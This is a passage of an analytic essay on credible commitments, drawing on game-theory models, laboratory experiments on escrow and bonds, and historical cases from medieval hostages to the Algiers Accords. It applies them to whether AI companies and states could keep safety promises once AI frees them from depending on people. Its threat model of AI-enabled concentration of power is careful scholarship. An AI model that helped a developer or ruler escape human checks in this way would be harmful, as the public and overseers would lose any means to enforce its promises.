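Suppose instead that the captains meet regularly at court, and that if the leader cheats one of them, they all refuse to fight for him again. His promise is still not credible, because he can keep the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrives and defeats him, and that income is worth 360. The promise becomes credible only if the court can depose him at once, since cheating then gets him nothing. A leader who wants to win power therefore has good reason to set up a body that can remove him.

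A court that can only withhold support is weak because its threat depends on someone else attacking. The share of revenue that such a court can make the leader pay is at most

qλ/(r + λ)

where λ is the yearly rate of challenges, r is the discount rate, and q is the leader's chance of surviving a challenge. With even odds and a 5 percent discount rate, the limit is 40 percent if challengers arrive every five years on average, far short of the 83 percent that the captains require. If challengers arrive once a century, it falls to about 8 percent. A ruler whom nobody will ever challenge can't credibly promise such a court anything.

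These promises are made to insiders, whereas promises of self-restraint are usually made to the public. Myerson notes that a leader's reputation at court may not suffer if he cheats people whom the courtiers regard as outsiders. But courtiers can treat a breach of a wider rule, such as a constitution, as if the leader had cheated one of them. They are more likely to do so if he has always proclaimed his loyalty to the rule. Employees who joined an AI company because of its safety pledge might react similarly to a breach of that pledge, provided they had the power to act on it.

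Officials can restrain a ruler without deposing him. In a model by Dragu and Polborn (2013), administrators put less effort into illegal policies if they fear punishment after the ruler loses power. The ruler may then prefer a legal policy they will carry out well to an illegal one they will carry out badly. Each administrator's choice depends on what the others do, so the same laws may restrain a ruler in one country and not in another.

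A council without any power does little to make a ruler's promises credible. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain autocrats only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. By that standard, an AI company's advisory board is a weak check if it can't stop a project or replace the chief executive.

### Selling power for a promise

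The economist Daron Acemoglu (2003) argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that political power prevents efficient deals because nobody stands above the parties to enforce them. For example, people may be unable to pay a ruler to give up power that harms them more than it benefits him. By contrast, the political Coase theorem, as stated in the experimental paper *The Political Coase Theorem*, holds that without transaction costs people should agree on efficient policies however bargaining power is distributed.

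If a ruler takes 20 a year from his subjects and ruins another 10 of their income in the process, both he and they would be better off if they paid him 25 a year to stop. But if he keeps his army, he can accept the 25 and go on taking the 20. If he disbands it first, his subjects no longer have any reason to pay him. A single payment in advance doesn't help, since he would then have both the money and the army.

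The holder of power also has reason to distrust a deal that trades power for payment. A company that shared its most capable AI in return for a guaranteed income, for example, would need someone to enforce the guarantee. The two sides can avoid this problem by trading in small installments, so that neither ever has much to gain by stopping, but this works only if no single installment changes who could win a fight.

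### When power shifts

War wastes lives and resources, so two states that foresee its result should both prefer to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) gave several reasons why they may fail to agree, including that states cannot commit themselves to keep a bargain. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but it will want new terms once it is stronger.

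Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, works out when this leads to war. To use illustrative numbers, two states share benefits of 10 a year, and with a discount factor δ of 0.9 the whole stream is worth 100. War would destroy a fifth of it and give the remaining 80 to the winner. Each side has an even chance of winning this year, so each can expect 40 from fighting now.

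By next year the rising state's chance of winning will be 90 percent. It could then secure 72 by fighting, and it won't settle for less. The most it can credibly offer the declining state is therefore all 10 of this year's benefits and, from next year, the remaining 28, which is worth 25.2 today. That comes to 35.2, so the declining state does better by attacking at once, which yields 40. An equal split that both sides kept would have given each 50.

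If the rising state's chance were going to reach only 60 percent, the most it could offer would be worth 56.8, and a deal would be possible. In this example, war becomes certain once the chance exceeds about 83 percent. This threshold applies if the declining state receives everything saved by avoiding a war next year. If the rising state can make take-it-or-leave-it offers and keep those savings, a chance of about 58 percent is enough to cause war.

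Powell's general result is that fighting is unavoidable if the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides would save by not fighting. This holds even if neither side is mistaken about the other. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds the same mechanism in models of domestic politics. For example, a new democracy may be unable to prevent a coup because the rich know that its promise of low taxes will last only as long as they can threaten a coup.

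Powell (2006) shows that three kinds of commitment problem in Fearon's work share this cause: preventive war, attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. His examples of the last include the Golan Heights in the 1967 Six-Day War. Advanced chips and AI models could also be examples, because a state that gave them up would be weaker in the next negotiation.

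Decisive AI capability would be an extreme case. If the rising state were certain to win a war next year, the most it could promise in the example would be this year's 10 plus the 20 that the war would destroy. If it could also win without destroying anything, it could promise only the 10.

Powell is more cautious about how often the condition holds in practice. It requires a very large shift in power, and states can offset part of a shift by moving money from civilian uses to arms. The simple model also assumes that both sides know how power will shift. A government unsure whether a rival's AI project will succeed has more reason to wait, although it may also overestimate the project and attack unnecessarily.

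In the model, a promise fails because the rising state cannot commit itself to keeping it later, so it helps to increase what that state can hand over now. Powell mentions borrowing and foreign aid as ways to do this. In the example, an extra payment of 4.8 this year would remove the declining state's reason to attack. A bond could also remove it if a third party held the bond where neither state could seize it, but if one state is about to become dominant, there may soon be no such place.

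### If the promisor no longer needs anyone

The merchants can punish the ruler because he wants their taxes. The captains can punish the leader because he needs them to survive the next battle, and administrators can delay his orders because he needs someone to carry them out. The models differ in how people coordinate, but in all of them the promisor needs the people who can punish him.

Myerson's result rests on the explicit assumption that every regime eventually faces a challenge it can survive only with the voluntary efforts of its captains. He adds that courtiers have to control recruitment, because a leader who could always recruit new supporters would have no reason to reward the old ones. AI systems that could fight and govern would give a leader an almost unlimited supply of recruits that would not need a share of the revenue.

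AI could also make competent help safer for a ruler. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that building a coalition of supporters is key to an autocrat's survival, and that dictators tend to end up with loyal but incompetent subordinates. A ruler with loyal and competent AI would not have to accept incompetence in exchange for loyalty. An AI administrator also would not fear prosecution under the next government, the fear that makes human officials hesitate in Dragu and Polborn's model.

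The repeated-game condition shows how much of people's cooperation AI would have to replace before the promise fails. Suppose that cooperation is at first worth 2 a year to the promisor, with B at 10 and δ at 0.95. The promise holds as long as S is at least 0.53, so it fails once AI can replace about three-quarters of what the promisor would lose without those people. They could still be doing a quarter of the work and have too little leverage to make the promisor keep its promise.

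The promise may fail before any of this happens. If the promisor sees a 10 percent chance each year that AI will free it from needing anyone, cooperation is worth less to it, but still enough for it to keep the promise. At 15 percent, cooperation is worth too little for that. If B rises with the promisor's capability, as seems likely, the promise fails sooner.

One reply is that the promisor may not become completely independent for a long time. AI systems run on chips that need factories, electricity and repairs, and until robots can do nearly all of this work, the promisor will depend on people. It may also need soldiers, or at least a public that doesn't sabotage power lines. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a capable model immediately makes its owner all-powerful. The strength of the objection depends on which people remain necessary and what they can withhold.

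Suppliers look strongest where there are few of them. The only supplier of an essential machine can impose a full boycott by refusing to sell, which one merchant among 10,000 cannot do. But chips that the promisor already has will keep running after deliveries stop. A boycott by chipmakers therefore threatens the promisor's growth more than its existing power, so it hurts most when competitors can still buy chips.

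A rival state that could still retaliate after an attack reduces what the promisor would gain by attacking, even if the two never trade. But a rival that expects to lose this ability soon is in the position of Powell's declining state and may act while it can. The period when rivals can still check the promisor could therefore also be the most dangerous.

Supporters have their best chance to constrain a promisor before the promisor succeeds. In Myerson's model, people refuse to help a leader to power if they expect him to become a tyrant, and Myerson regards historical tyrannies as cases in which early supporters failed to foresee the outcome. On this view, engineers and investors who expect an AI company to stop needing them should demand strong powers over it now. They may not do so, because they can benefit without trusting the company. Myerson's captains have to trust their leader because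 their reward comes after the victory, whereas engineers are paid every month and can sell their shares, so they can help build the system without believing any promise about its use.

Even if they ask for such powers, those powers must still work after the change that makes them necessary. A right to dismiss the chief executive is useful only while the guards and the computers obey the replacement. A share of the capability itself would keep its value longest, which is the reasoning behind proposed technology-sharing pacts. But sharing it raises the same problem as the Golan Heights, because whoever gives away a source of power must then rely on the recipient's restraint.

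## Experiments on bonds, escrow and punishment

In the models, people weigh what they would gain by breaking a promise against what they would lose. Researchers have tested this assumption by paying volunteers to play simplified versions of the same games, in which the experimenter sets the gain and the bond.

### Escrow in the trust game

Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, recruited 288 people, mostly students at two English universities. In each round the counterpart has 2 points and can keep them or give them to the promisor, which turns them into 8. The promisor then either splits the 8 equally or keeps them all. Keeping them all earns the promisor 4 more points than splitting them, so only a bond worth more than 4 should deter it.

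Everyone first played five rounds without bonds. About half of the promisors shared at the start, but sharing soon became rarer, and counterparts grew less willing to hand over their points. In the next ten rounds, promisors in some sessions could put 3 points in escrow before the counterpart decided. In other sessions they could put in either 3 or 6 points, and a control group had no escrow. The computer destroyed the bond if the promisor kept all 8 points and otherwise returned it. The table compares the control group with promisors who chose the largest bond available. The average payoffs are calculated from the paper's counts.

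| Bond | Counterparts who relied on the promisor | Promisors who then shared | Counterpart's average payoff | Promisor's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None possible | 40% | 41% | 1.85 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 59% | 39% | 1.75 | 2.71 |
| 6 | 92% | 97% | 3.74 | 3.63 |

The bond of 6 worked almost perfectly, and both sides earned more than without a bond. Promisors who could post it did so 76 percent of the time. Bracht and Feltovich also describe an older experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters in which a "dictator" taxes a "peasant" who has invested. Both earned much more when the dictator had to fix the tax before the peasant decided how much to invest.

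The bond of 3 did some harm. It led more counterparts to rely on the promisor, but promisors were no more likely to share, and the counterparts would have done better to keep their 2 points. Promisors still had good reason to offer it. In the sessions where 3 was the largest bond allowed, promisors who posted it averaged 2.71 points and those who posted nothing averaged 1.09. Counterparts became warier over the ten rounds as promisors shared less. When an AI company posts its first large bond, the public might not have had any such practice.

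In other sessions the computer chose the bond, and this made little difference. Counterparts relied on an imposed bond of 3 in 59 percent of cases, about as often as on a chosen one. They relied on an imposed bond of 6 every time, and 95 percent of promisors then shared. A bond required by a regulator may therefore work about as well as one a firm volunteers. The finding fits Raub's model, in which such a deposit can bind a promisor but doesn't work as a signal.

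Counterparts cared what else the promisor could have posted. When the promisor chose a bond of 3 though 6 was possible, only 23 percent relied on it. But only 32 percent relied on it when the computer chose the 3, so counterparts were probably comparing the bond with the larger one more than judging the promisor's motives.

### Who receives the forfeited hostage

In the escrow experiment a forfeited bond simply disappeared. Other experiments suggest that people are more trusting if they would receive it themselves.

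Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, tested a model of hostage posting in several experiments. The results supported both the idea that players look ahead and expect each other to follow their incentives at every step, and maximin, the idea that players pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A companion article by the same researchers, *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, reports further experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which either side can gain by cheating the other.

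These two ways of choosing require different hostages. In the trust game described earlier, the promisor gains 50 by breaking its promise and the counterpart loses 60. A counterpart that expects the promisor to follow its incentives needs a hostage worth more than 50 to the promisor, while one that looks only at the worst case needs to receive something worth at least 60 to itself. The strong effect of compensation that Raub reports comes from the 1993 work and later experiments by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens.

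This caution is reasonable, because people do not always follow their incentives. In the escrow experiment, promisors with 6 points at stake kept the money on 10 of 278 occasions and so earned 2 points instead of 4. Andreoni and Varian, whose work Bracht and Feltovich review, let players offer to pay each other for cooperating. Only about 70 percent cooperated even when the offers were large enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

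Sending a forfeited bond to charity removes the counterpart's temptation to contrive a breach, but these results suggest that it may also make the bond less persuasive. Some losses are too large to compensate, so no bond would satisfy a rival state that feared destruction and judged a promise by its worst outcome.

### Whether enforcement crowds out trust

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan concluded from experiments they published in 2002 that a binding contract may also prevent trust from developing. When someone cooperates under a binding contract, the other side can attribute the cooperation to the contract. In *Doing Away with Lawyers*, an account of the research for nonprofit managers, Magee writes that informal promises instead let the parties infer that each other's motives are pure. Kuwabara, in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, lists the 2002 paper among a growing number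 of studies in which devices for enforcing cooperation weakened people's own motivation to cooperate.

A weak penalty may be worse than a severe one or none at all. In an experiment by Houser and colleagues that Bracht and Feltovich summarize, investors asked for a certain return and could threaten a penalty if they received less. Without a threat, people typically returned something, but less than the investor asked for. Under a severe threat they returned exactly the amount requested, and under a mild one they often returned nothing. The pattern was the same when a computer issued the threats at random, so resentment of the investor can't be the whole explanation.

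Bracht and Feltovich looked for the same effect in their data and found little of it. In sessions that allowed or imposed bonds, when the promisor faced a bond of 3 or no bond, counterparts relied on the promisor 37 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the control group. Promisors shared 36 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent in the control group. Most of the difference occurred in the early rounds.

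Other studies find that contracts and trust support each other. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger concluded this from data on business relationships, according to *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, an article from Zenger's university. In *After the deal*, Mislin, Campagna and Bottom had people negotiate an employment contract in the laboratory and then carry it out. Informal talk that built trust and sufficient contingent terms in the contract both improved how people carried it out. Andreoni found that even a money-back guarantee that sellers were free to ignore increased trust and honesty, though less than a binding one did.

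On balance, the risk of crowding out seems a poor reason to avoid a bond that is big enough to work, though a better reason to avoid a token fine. Malhotra and Murnighan's point about motives also implies that when a powerful promisor, such as an AI company, keeps its promises while a court can punish it, the public learns little about how the company would behave once the court no longer could.

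### Unequal power to punish

In a public-good experiment, each player decides how much to pay into a shared account that benefits the whole group. Players who pay in nothing still benefit, so contributions usually fall unless the others can punish non-contributors. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) reports a version in which some players could punish more effectively than others.

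Groups with unequal punishment powers cooperated as well as groups with equal powers, provided that punishment was equally effective on average. Strong players punished more and earned more than weak ones, but contributed similar amounts. The finding on contributions is less certain than the others because Nikiforakis and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that strong players contributed less.

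This is mildly encouraging for enforcers that are weaker than the party they watch. But weaker players in the experiment still had some power to punish the strong ones, as medieval merchants had some power over a city that wanted their taxes. The experiment did not include players who were immune to punishment.

Enforcers may also fear retaliation. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, note earlier findings that punishment provokes retaliation instead of cooperation and leaves people worse off overall. A weak enforcer facing a strong promisor has the most to lose from retaliation. According to *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (2025), experiments with unequal payoffs suggest that asymmetry can also be a barrier to cooperation.

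### What a good name is worth on eBay

Bonds and fines are explicit penalties, but a seller's reputation can also be measured in money. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports the first randomized field experiment on an internet reputation system. John Swanson, a co-author and established dealer in vintage postcards with a feedback score above 2,000, prepared matched pairs of lots. He sold one lot from each pair under his usual name and the other under one of seven new accounts, with the lots assigned at random. Buyers got the same service from every account and did not know that the sellers were the same person.

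Across 198 pairs, the established account sold 63 percent of its lots and the new accounts sold 56 percent. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 percent more, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, and some of the premium may reflect buyers' own experience with Swanson, because the established account drew more bids from previous customers.

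For a seller with 1,000 such lots a year, this bond could be large. A good name would bring in an extra $1,230 a year, which is worth about $24,600 at an interest rate of 5 percent. Cheating one buyer would gain him about $15. But he would lose the whole $24,600 only if a single complaint ruined his name.

A second, smaller experiment suggests that a complaint may do a seller little harm. The researchers bought some lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. They then listed 35 more pairs of lots. Accounts with complaints sold 40 percent of their lots and accounts without them sold 46 percent, a gap that chance could easily explain, and prices did not clearly differ. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the complaints were terse and came from accounts with no history.

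Even so, buyers had reason to care about a new seller's past ratings. In earlier eBay data, new sellers with one neutral or negative rating received another in 2.5 percent of sales, while those with a clean record received one in 0.7 percent. Resnick and colleagues think most buyers looked only at the overall score beside each listing, which hardly differed between the accounts, and never clicked through to the comments. They cite work by Cabral and Hortaçsu in which the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003. An AI company that disclosed a breach deep in a technical report might likewise lose few customers, even if many of them would have objected to the breach.

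More of eBay's buyers left feedback than theory predicts. About half did, although they gained nothing by warning strangers. Few buyers used an escrow service, which would have held their payment until they accepted the goods. It was probably not worth the trouble for a $15 lot of postcards.

### When the experimenter is the enforcer

The escrow experiment is good evidence that people respond to a forfeit once it exceeds what they would gain by cheating. But the computer caught every breach and always took the bond, so p was 1. If it had missed more than a third of breaches, the average loss from a 6-point bond would have been less than the 4 points promisors gained by keeping the money. Promisors also had no way to hide what they had done or to bribe the computer. A more demanding experiment would let them spend part of their winnings on getting the bond back.

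The stakes were also small. Participants in the escrow experiment took home about £10 each, half of it for turning up. But higher stakes do not make everyone dishonest. Bracht and Feltovich note that trust games without bonds have given similar results with as much as two weeks' income at stake. *A Public Dilemma* analyzes a television show in which contestants played a Prisoner's Dilemma for large sums. They cooperated 40 percent of the time, and those who had promised to cooperate were more likely to do so. Contestants paid no attention, though, to whether their opponent had promised the same.

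People may keep promises partly because they want to act consistently with what they have said. *Commitments and reciprocity in trust situations* (Vieth 2009) discusses this motive alongside two laboratory experiments. It is less clear that the motive would bind a company or government after the people who made the promise had left.

In the escrow experiment, the gain from cheating was also fixed, and everyone knew it in advance. No participant could win a prize that would have stopped the experimenter from collecting the forfeit. An AI developer's gain, by contrast, could grow after it had posted its bond, and could include the power to take the bond back.

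## Historical cases of rulers and states that bound themselves

Unlike participants in the escrow experiment, who could not take their bond back from the computer, kings and governments could sometimes reclaim theirs. They also had far more to gain by breaking a promise. Many still offered a bond or accepted one that somebody else imposed.

### Medieval hostages

Medieval rulers secured treaties, truces and debts by handing over hostages, often their own children. In 1193, when Richard I of England was a captive in Germany, his captors set his ransom at 150,000 marks. He had to pay 100,000 before leaving. He agreed to give 67 hostages as security for the rest, 60 to the emperor and seven to the duke of Austria, according to the Magna Carta Project, an academic commentary on the charter of 1215.

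If the giver broke the agreement, the holder could in principle kill the hostage. Historian Adam Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (2012) finds that people often broke such agreements but holders rarely carried out the threat. The history blogger Beach Combing, in *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times* (2012), gives Kosto's count as about thirty killings in 1,500 cases, or 2 percent.

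That 2 percent is lower than p, the chance of punishment after a breach, because it includes hostages whose givers kept their word. If the givers broke a third of the agreements, holders killed hostages after about 6 percent of breaches. A giver would then have to value the hostage's life at about 17 times the gain from a breach to be deterred. But holders could also starve or mutilate hostages or make them disappear, as Bennett and Weikert (2016) note in *The State of Play*, a survey of the field. They cite the Danish prince Cnut, who disfigured the hostages his father had received.

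In 1152, during a civil war, King Stephen of England was besieging John Marshal's castle at Newbury. Marshal asked for a truce, promised to surrender if no relief came, and gave his young son William, later regent for Henry III, as a hostage. He then used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, Marshal replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat.

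In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist David Friedman thinks Stephen overestimated how much Marshal valued his son William. Stephen also had nothing to gain by killing William once Marshal had broken his word, so the threat could work only if Marshal thought Stephen was the kind of man who would do it anyway.

The episode may not be typical, or even accurate. Thomas Asbridge, a biographer quoted in Get History's *William Marshal*, writes that giving one's children as hostages was common but forsaking a child for military advantage was not. A review in The Christian Science Monitor suggests Marshal may have been bluffing. The story comes from a verse biography written after William's death in 1219. The novelist Elizabeth Chadwick (2014) notes that no other source mentions a castle at Newbury, and that archaeologists who searched the traditional site found no evidence of one.

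King John had about thirty Welsh hostages hanged at Nottingham in 1212, according to the Magna Carta Project. But his willingness to kill hostages did not make taking them a reliable way to secure loyalty. In 1203 he took hostages from several Norman lords he suspected of disloyalty, and all but one of the suspects soon went over to the king of France. He was also slow to return hostages, even when the people who gave them had behaved well. The French nobleman Savaric de Mauléon had given him 17 by 1205, and one of them did not go home until March 1215. A giver who doesn't expect to get his hostage back has less reason to keep his side of the bargain.

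Most of these hostages bound a weaker party to a stronger one. Kings of Scots gave them to kings of England, and Richard gave them when he was a prisoner. Which side gave hostages could change with the balance of power. The historian Ryan Lavelle, in *Perceiving and Personifying Status and Submission in Pre-Viking England*, cites Kosto's observation that the Franks mainly received hostages until about 840 and afterward gave them to the Vikings.

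King John's barons tried to bind him through Magna Carta, which required him to return his English hostages at once and allowed 25 barons to seize his castles and lands if he broke its terms. The pope annulled the charter within about ten weeks, and John and the barons went to war.

Historians disagree about how hostages worked. Lavelle leaned toward an underlying threat of violence in earlier work on the Viking age, while Kosto and others emphasize status and alliance. In 655 Ecgfrith, the son of King Oswiu of Northumbria, was a hostage at the Mercian court when his father went to war with Mercia, and the chronicler Bede does not suggest that anyone harmed him. If hostages served mainly to display rank and build ties between families, the small number of killings is weak evidence of whether the threat worked. Hostages also differed from a deposit held by a bank, because holders who raised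 an enemy's heir might hope to make a friend of him.

### Embargoes on trading cities

Foreign merchants who held no security from a city could still punish it by withdrawing their trade, as long as the city wanted them back. In 1358 the Hanseatic League withdrew its trade from Bruges to make the ruler uphold the League's privileges against the local merchants' guild. Bruges came to terms in 1360 and confirmed the privileges. The case fits Greif, Milgrom and Weingast's model of guild boycotts.

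In *Social Capital and Collusion*, the economists Roberta Dessí and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2003) argue that the model is wrong about most guilds. They point out that merchants got around the boycotts. Smugglers, some from Hanseatic towns, weakened the boycott of Bruges. When the merchants of Pisa stopped trading with Sicily in 1137 because its ruler had confiscated goods, the Genoese and Venetians kept trading there. When the Venetians later boycotted Alexandria and Beirut, merchants from smaller trading nations took their place. Most large trading centers had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, usually rivals, so a ruler could cheat one and still trade with the others.

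Some rulers feared attack by another state more than they feared losing trade. *The Political Economy of Merchant Guilds* (Dessí and Ogilvie, 2004) describes two cases in which another state was the effective enforcer. After the ruler of Ceuta, in North Africa, seized Genoese goods in 1231, the Genoese navy attacked him. Barcelona's merchants kept their privileges in Tunis and Alexandria from 1250 to 1264 through diplomacy and military threats by their own king, James I.

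Most guilds consisted of local merchants, who could not take their trade elsewhere. A ruler strong enough to seize their goods could also punish them for a boycott, while a ruler too weak to do either did not need a guild to restrain him. A government's own citizens and companies would face the same difficulty if they were supposed to enforce its promises about AI.

Dessí and Ogilvie argue that rulers supported guilds because guilds helped them collect taxes. Suppose a town's trade can bear a tax of 100 in a good year and 60 in a bad one, both are equally likely, and only the tax collector knows which kind of year it is. He can report a bad year every time and keep the difference, so the ruler receives 60. In theory the collector could have bought this advantage from the ruler in advance, but he seldom had the capital. Merchants could pool their money and pay the ruler nearly 80 every year,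 the average of the two. In return he exempted them from other taxes and let them exclude competitors, so their customers paid higher prices.

This is a convincing account of why so many towns had merchant guilds. But a guild that began as a cartel could still hurt a foreign ruler by leaving, and Dessí and Ogilvie accept that a large guild's partial embargo could have some effect. Such an embargo mattered most when the guild controlled goods with no close substitute.

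*The Emergence of Property Rights Enforcement in Early Trade* (2007) partly addresses the problem of leaks with a computer simulation. Fifty traders move among five towns, where thieves initially take half of a trader's goods and the ruler takes a share. Each guild avoids the towns with the worst protection without consulting the other guilds. Rulers adjust their policies according to what has earned them money, and they can end up protecting property well. The simulation shows only that this could have happened. Its guilds also all use the same rule to choose which towns to avoid, which largely coordinates them even though they don't consult each other.

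In *Cities of Commerce* (2013), the historian Oscar Gelderblom instead argues that merchants' best protection was the competition among Bruges, Antwerp and Amsterdam to attract them, since they could move from one city to another.

### The English Crown's debts after 1688

Someone who has lent money to a king can't get it back by leaving. In 1672 Charles II of England suspended repayment of more than £1 million in loans, much of it from goldsmith bankers. In 1688 his brother James II fled the country, and Parliament then gave the throne to William and Mary on terms that barred them from raising taxes without its consent.

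Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the settlement following England's Revolution of 1688 made the Crown's promise to repay believable. Parliament now voted taxes to cover particular loans, represented many of the lenders, and had just helped to replace a king. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 8 percent in 1694, when it borrowed from the new Bank of England, and to 3 percent by 1739.

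Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh tested the claim that England's constitutional change of 1688 lowered its interest rates in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006). They found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and moved together with Dutch rates. A constitutional change in England cannot explain a fall in rates that also occurred in Holland. Lenders also seem to have needed a generation or more of repayment before they trusted the new arrangement.

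These findings are weaker evidence against North and Weingast's point about the amount borrowed. A government that multiplies its debt by 17 while fighting France would normally have to pay more interest, so the high rates of the 1690s are compatible with greater trust. But the war also gave William a reason to borrow that earlier kings had lacked, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from the war and how much from greater trust.

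Parliament could default too, and David Stasavage suggested in *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007) that credit depended on which party was in power. The Whig party included many government creditors, while the Tories drew more support from landowners, who paid much of the tax that serviced the debt. Borrowing costs tended to be lower when the Whigs governed, and they fell lastingly only after the party's long dominance began in 1715.

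Stasavage's explanation matters for any promisor that gives someone else a veto. Lenders no longer had to trust the king as much, but they had to trust a majority in Parliament, which an election could change. An AI company that lets its board halt a project likewise asks the public to trust the board's current and future members.

The arrangement could restrain William because he needed money every year to fight a stronger neighbor. In terms of Myerson's model, challengers came often, and the king's supporters could depose him.

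### Why states repay foreign lenders

Foreign lenders have no seats in Parliament, and for most of history they could not sue a government that refused to pay. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, in *This Time Is Different* (2009), counted about 250 defaults on foreign debt since 1800. Yet foreign government bonds traded in London and New York earned an average of about 7 percent a year after inflation between 1815 and 2016, even counting defaults, according to *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo* (2019) by Josefin Meyer, Reinhart and Christoph Trebesch. Governments rarely repudiated a debt completely, and creditors typically lost less than half of their claim in a restructuring.

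The usual explanation is that a government repays because it will want to borrow again. Jeremy Bulow and Rogoff showed in *Sovereign Debt* (1989) that the threat of losing access to loans may not deter default. Suppose a country has alternating good and bad years. It borrows 10 in each bad year and repays 10.50 in the next good one. In a good year it could instead default, deposit 9.52 of the 10.50 abroad at 5 percent interest, and keep the other 0.98. The next year it would withdraw 10, the amount it would otherwise have borrowed. It could do the same in every later good year.

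Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lenders must be able to impose some loss besides cutting off credit, for instance by interfering with the country's trade. Their argument requires a bank abroad that will accept a defaulter's money and reliably return it. If every bank refused, or if the old creditors could seize the deposit, the threat of cutting off credit would work again, but it would depend on the banks acting together, as a merchants' boycott did.

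Michael Tomz, in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), found that over three centuries investors charged unfamiliar governments more until those governments had built up a record of repayment. Investors usually refused new loans to defaulters until the defaulters settled, and were more forgiving if a default had occurred in hard times. During the 1930s most Latin American governments defaulted, but Argentina kept paying. Some historians think it did so for fear of losing the British market for its beef. Tomz replied that Argentina also paid its American creditors, whose government had much less trade to withhold.

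Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier argued that force was important. In *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (2010), they studied defaults between 1870 and 1913, when creditor governments sometimes sent warships or took over a defaulter's finances. Countries treated this way resumed payment sooner and afterward borrowed more cheaply. In *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary* (2005), they found that bond prices for countries within the American sphere of influence rose by an average of 74 percent after President Theodore Roosevelt announced that the United States would police its neighbors' foreign obligations. In 1905 American officials began collecting customs duties in the Dominican Republic and set aside 55 percent for its creditors.

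Tomz doubts that creditors' governments often used force simply because bonds went unpaid. The powers that blockaded Venezuela in 1902, for example, were also seeking compensation for their citizens' injuries and lost property. Whatever the motives, creditors could take over customs houses only in countries too weak to stop them.

American states in the 1840s were much harder to force to repay. Eight of them defaulted, and many of their lenders were British. The federal constitution shielded the states from most lawsuits, and Britain was very unlikely to invade over unpaid bonds. William English found in *Understanding the Costs of Sovereign Default* (1996) that most of the states nevertheless repaid, apparently to regain access to credit, although Mississippi never did. This is some of the best evidence that a promisor may keep its word to people who can't force it to. But the states still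 needed capital for canals, railroads and banks, and their debts were modest compared with what they could gain from future borrowing.

Creditors have more power over a government when its payments pass through a third party. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, most bondholders accepted new bonds worth far less. A few holdouts refused and sued in New York. The court could seize few of Argentina's assets, but in 2012 it forbade the country to pay the new bondholders without also paying the holdouts. In 2014 Argentina sent $539 million to Bank of New York Mellon for the new bondholders. The bank would not pass it on for fear of violating the order, and Argentina defaulted again. Two years later a new government settled with the largest holdouts for about $4.65 billion.

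### The Algiers Accords

In January 1981 Iran held 52 Americans from the US embassy in Tehran, and the United States had frozen billions of dollars in Iranian assets. If either country released what it held first, the other could refuse to do the same.

Algeria brokered an escrow arrangement between Iran and the United States. Under the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria*, a central bank acceptable to both sides would hold the money in the Algerian central bank's name, and the two sides chose the Bank of England. The United States moved about $8 billion there, and Algeria was to authorize payment once it had certified that all 52 hostages had left Iran. They flew out on January 20. About $2.9 billion then went to Iran, and most of the rest repaid bank loans or stayed in escrow for disputed ones.

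The release condition was unusually easy to verify, because Algerian officials could count the hostages as they boarded the planes. The exchange was also over within a day, so the agent did not have to withstand pressure for years.

The accords set up a longer-lasting arrangement to secure American claims against Iran. A new tribunal in The Hague would decide the claims, and a Security Account at a Dutch bank would pay the awards. The account was to start with $1 billion, and Iran had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award. The treaty text published by the Dutch government on Overheid.nl limits the account to this use and gives the banks immunity from the signatories' courts when they carry out their role.

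The tribunal awarded American claimants more than $2 billion, and because money was already in the account, they could collect without pursuing Iranian property around the world. The obligation to add money was weaker, and Iran stopped replenishing the account after November 1992. In a settlement that the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) recorded, however, Iran let leftover funds at the Bank of England go into the account as part of a $70 million payment that the United States owed it.

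The United States asked the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal to order Iran to restore the account to the full $500 million. According to *Iran-United States Claims Tribunal Reports, Volume 36*, Iran argued that it had no duty to do so if the account already held enough for any future awards. By 1999 only two claims by American nationals remained, which Iran could cite in support. The United States answered that it had a large counterclaim pending. In December 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had been out of compliance since 1992. The shortfall was still in dispute in September 2003, when the tribunal held another hearing about the account.

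Iran's argument has some merit, since a bond can reasonably shrink as the claims against it run out. But the episode shows a weakness of bonds that the promisor must keep adding to. Although Iran could not withdraw its deposits, it could decline to make more, and the tribunal had no way to seize the money.

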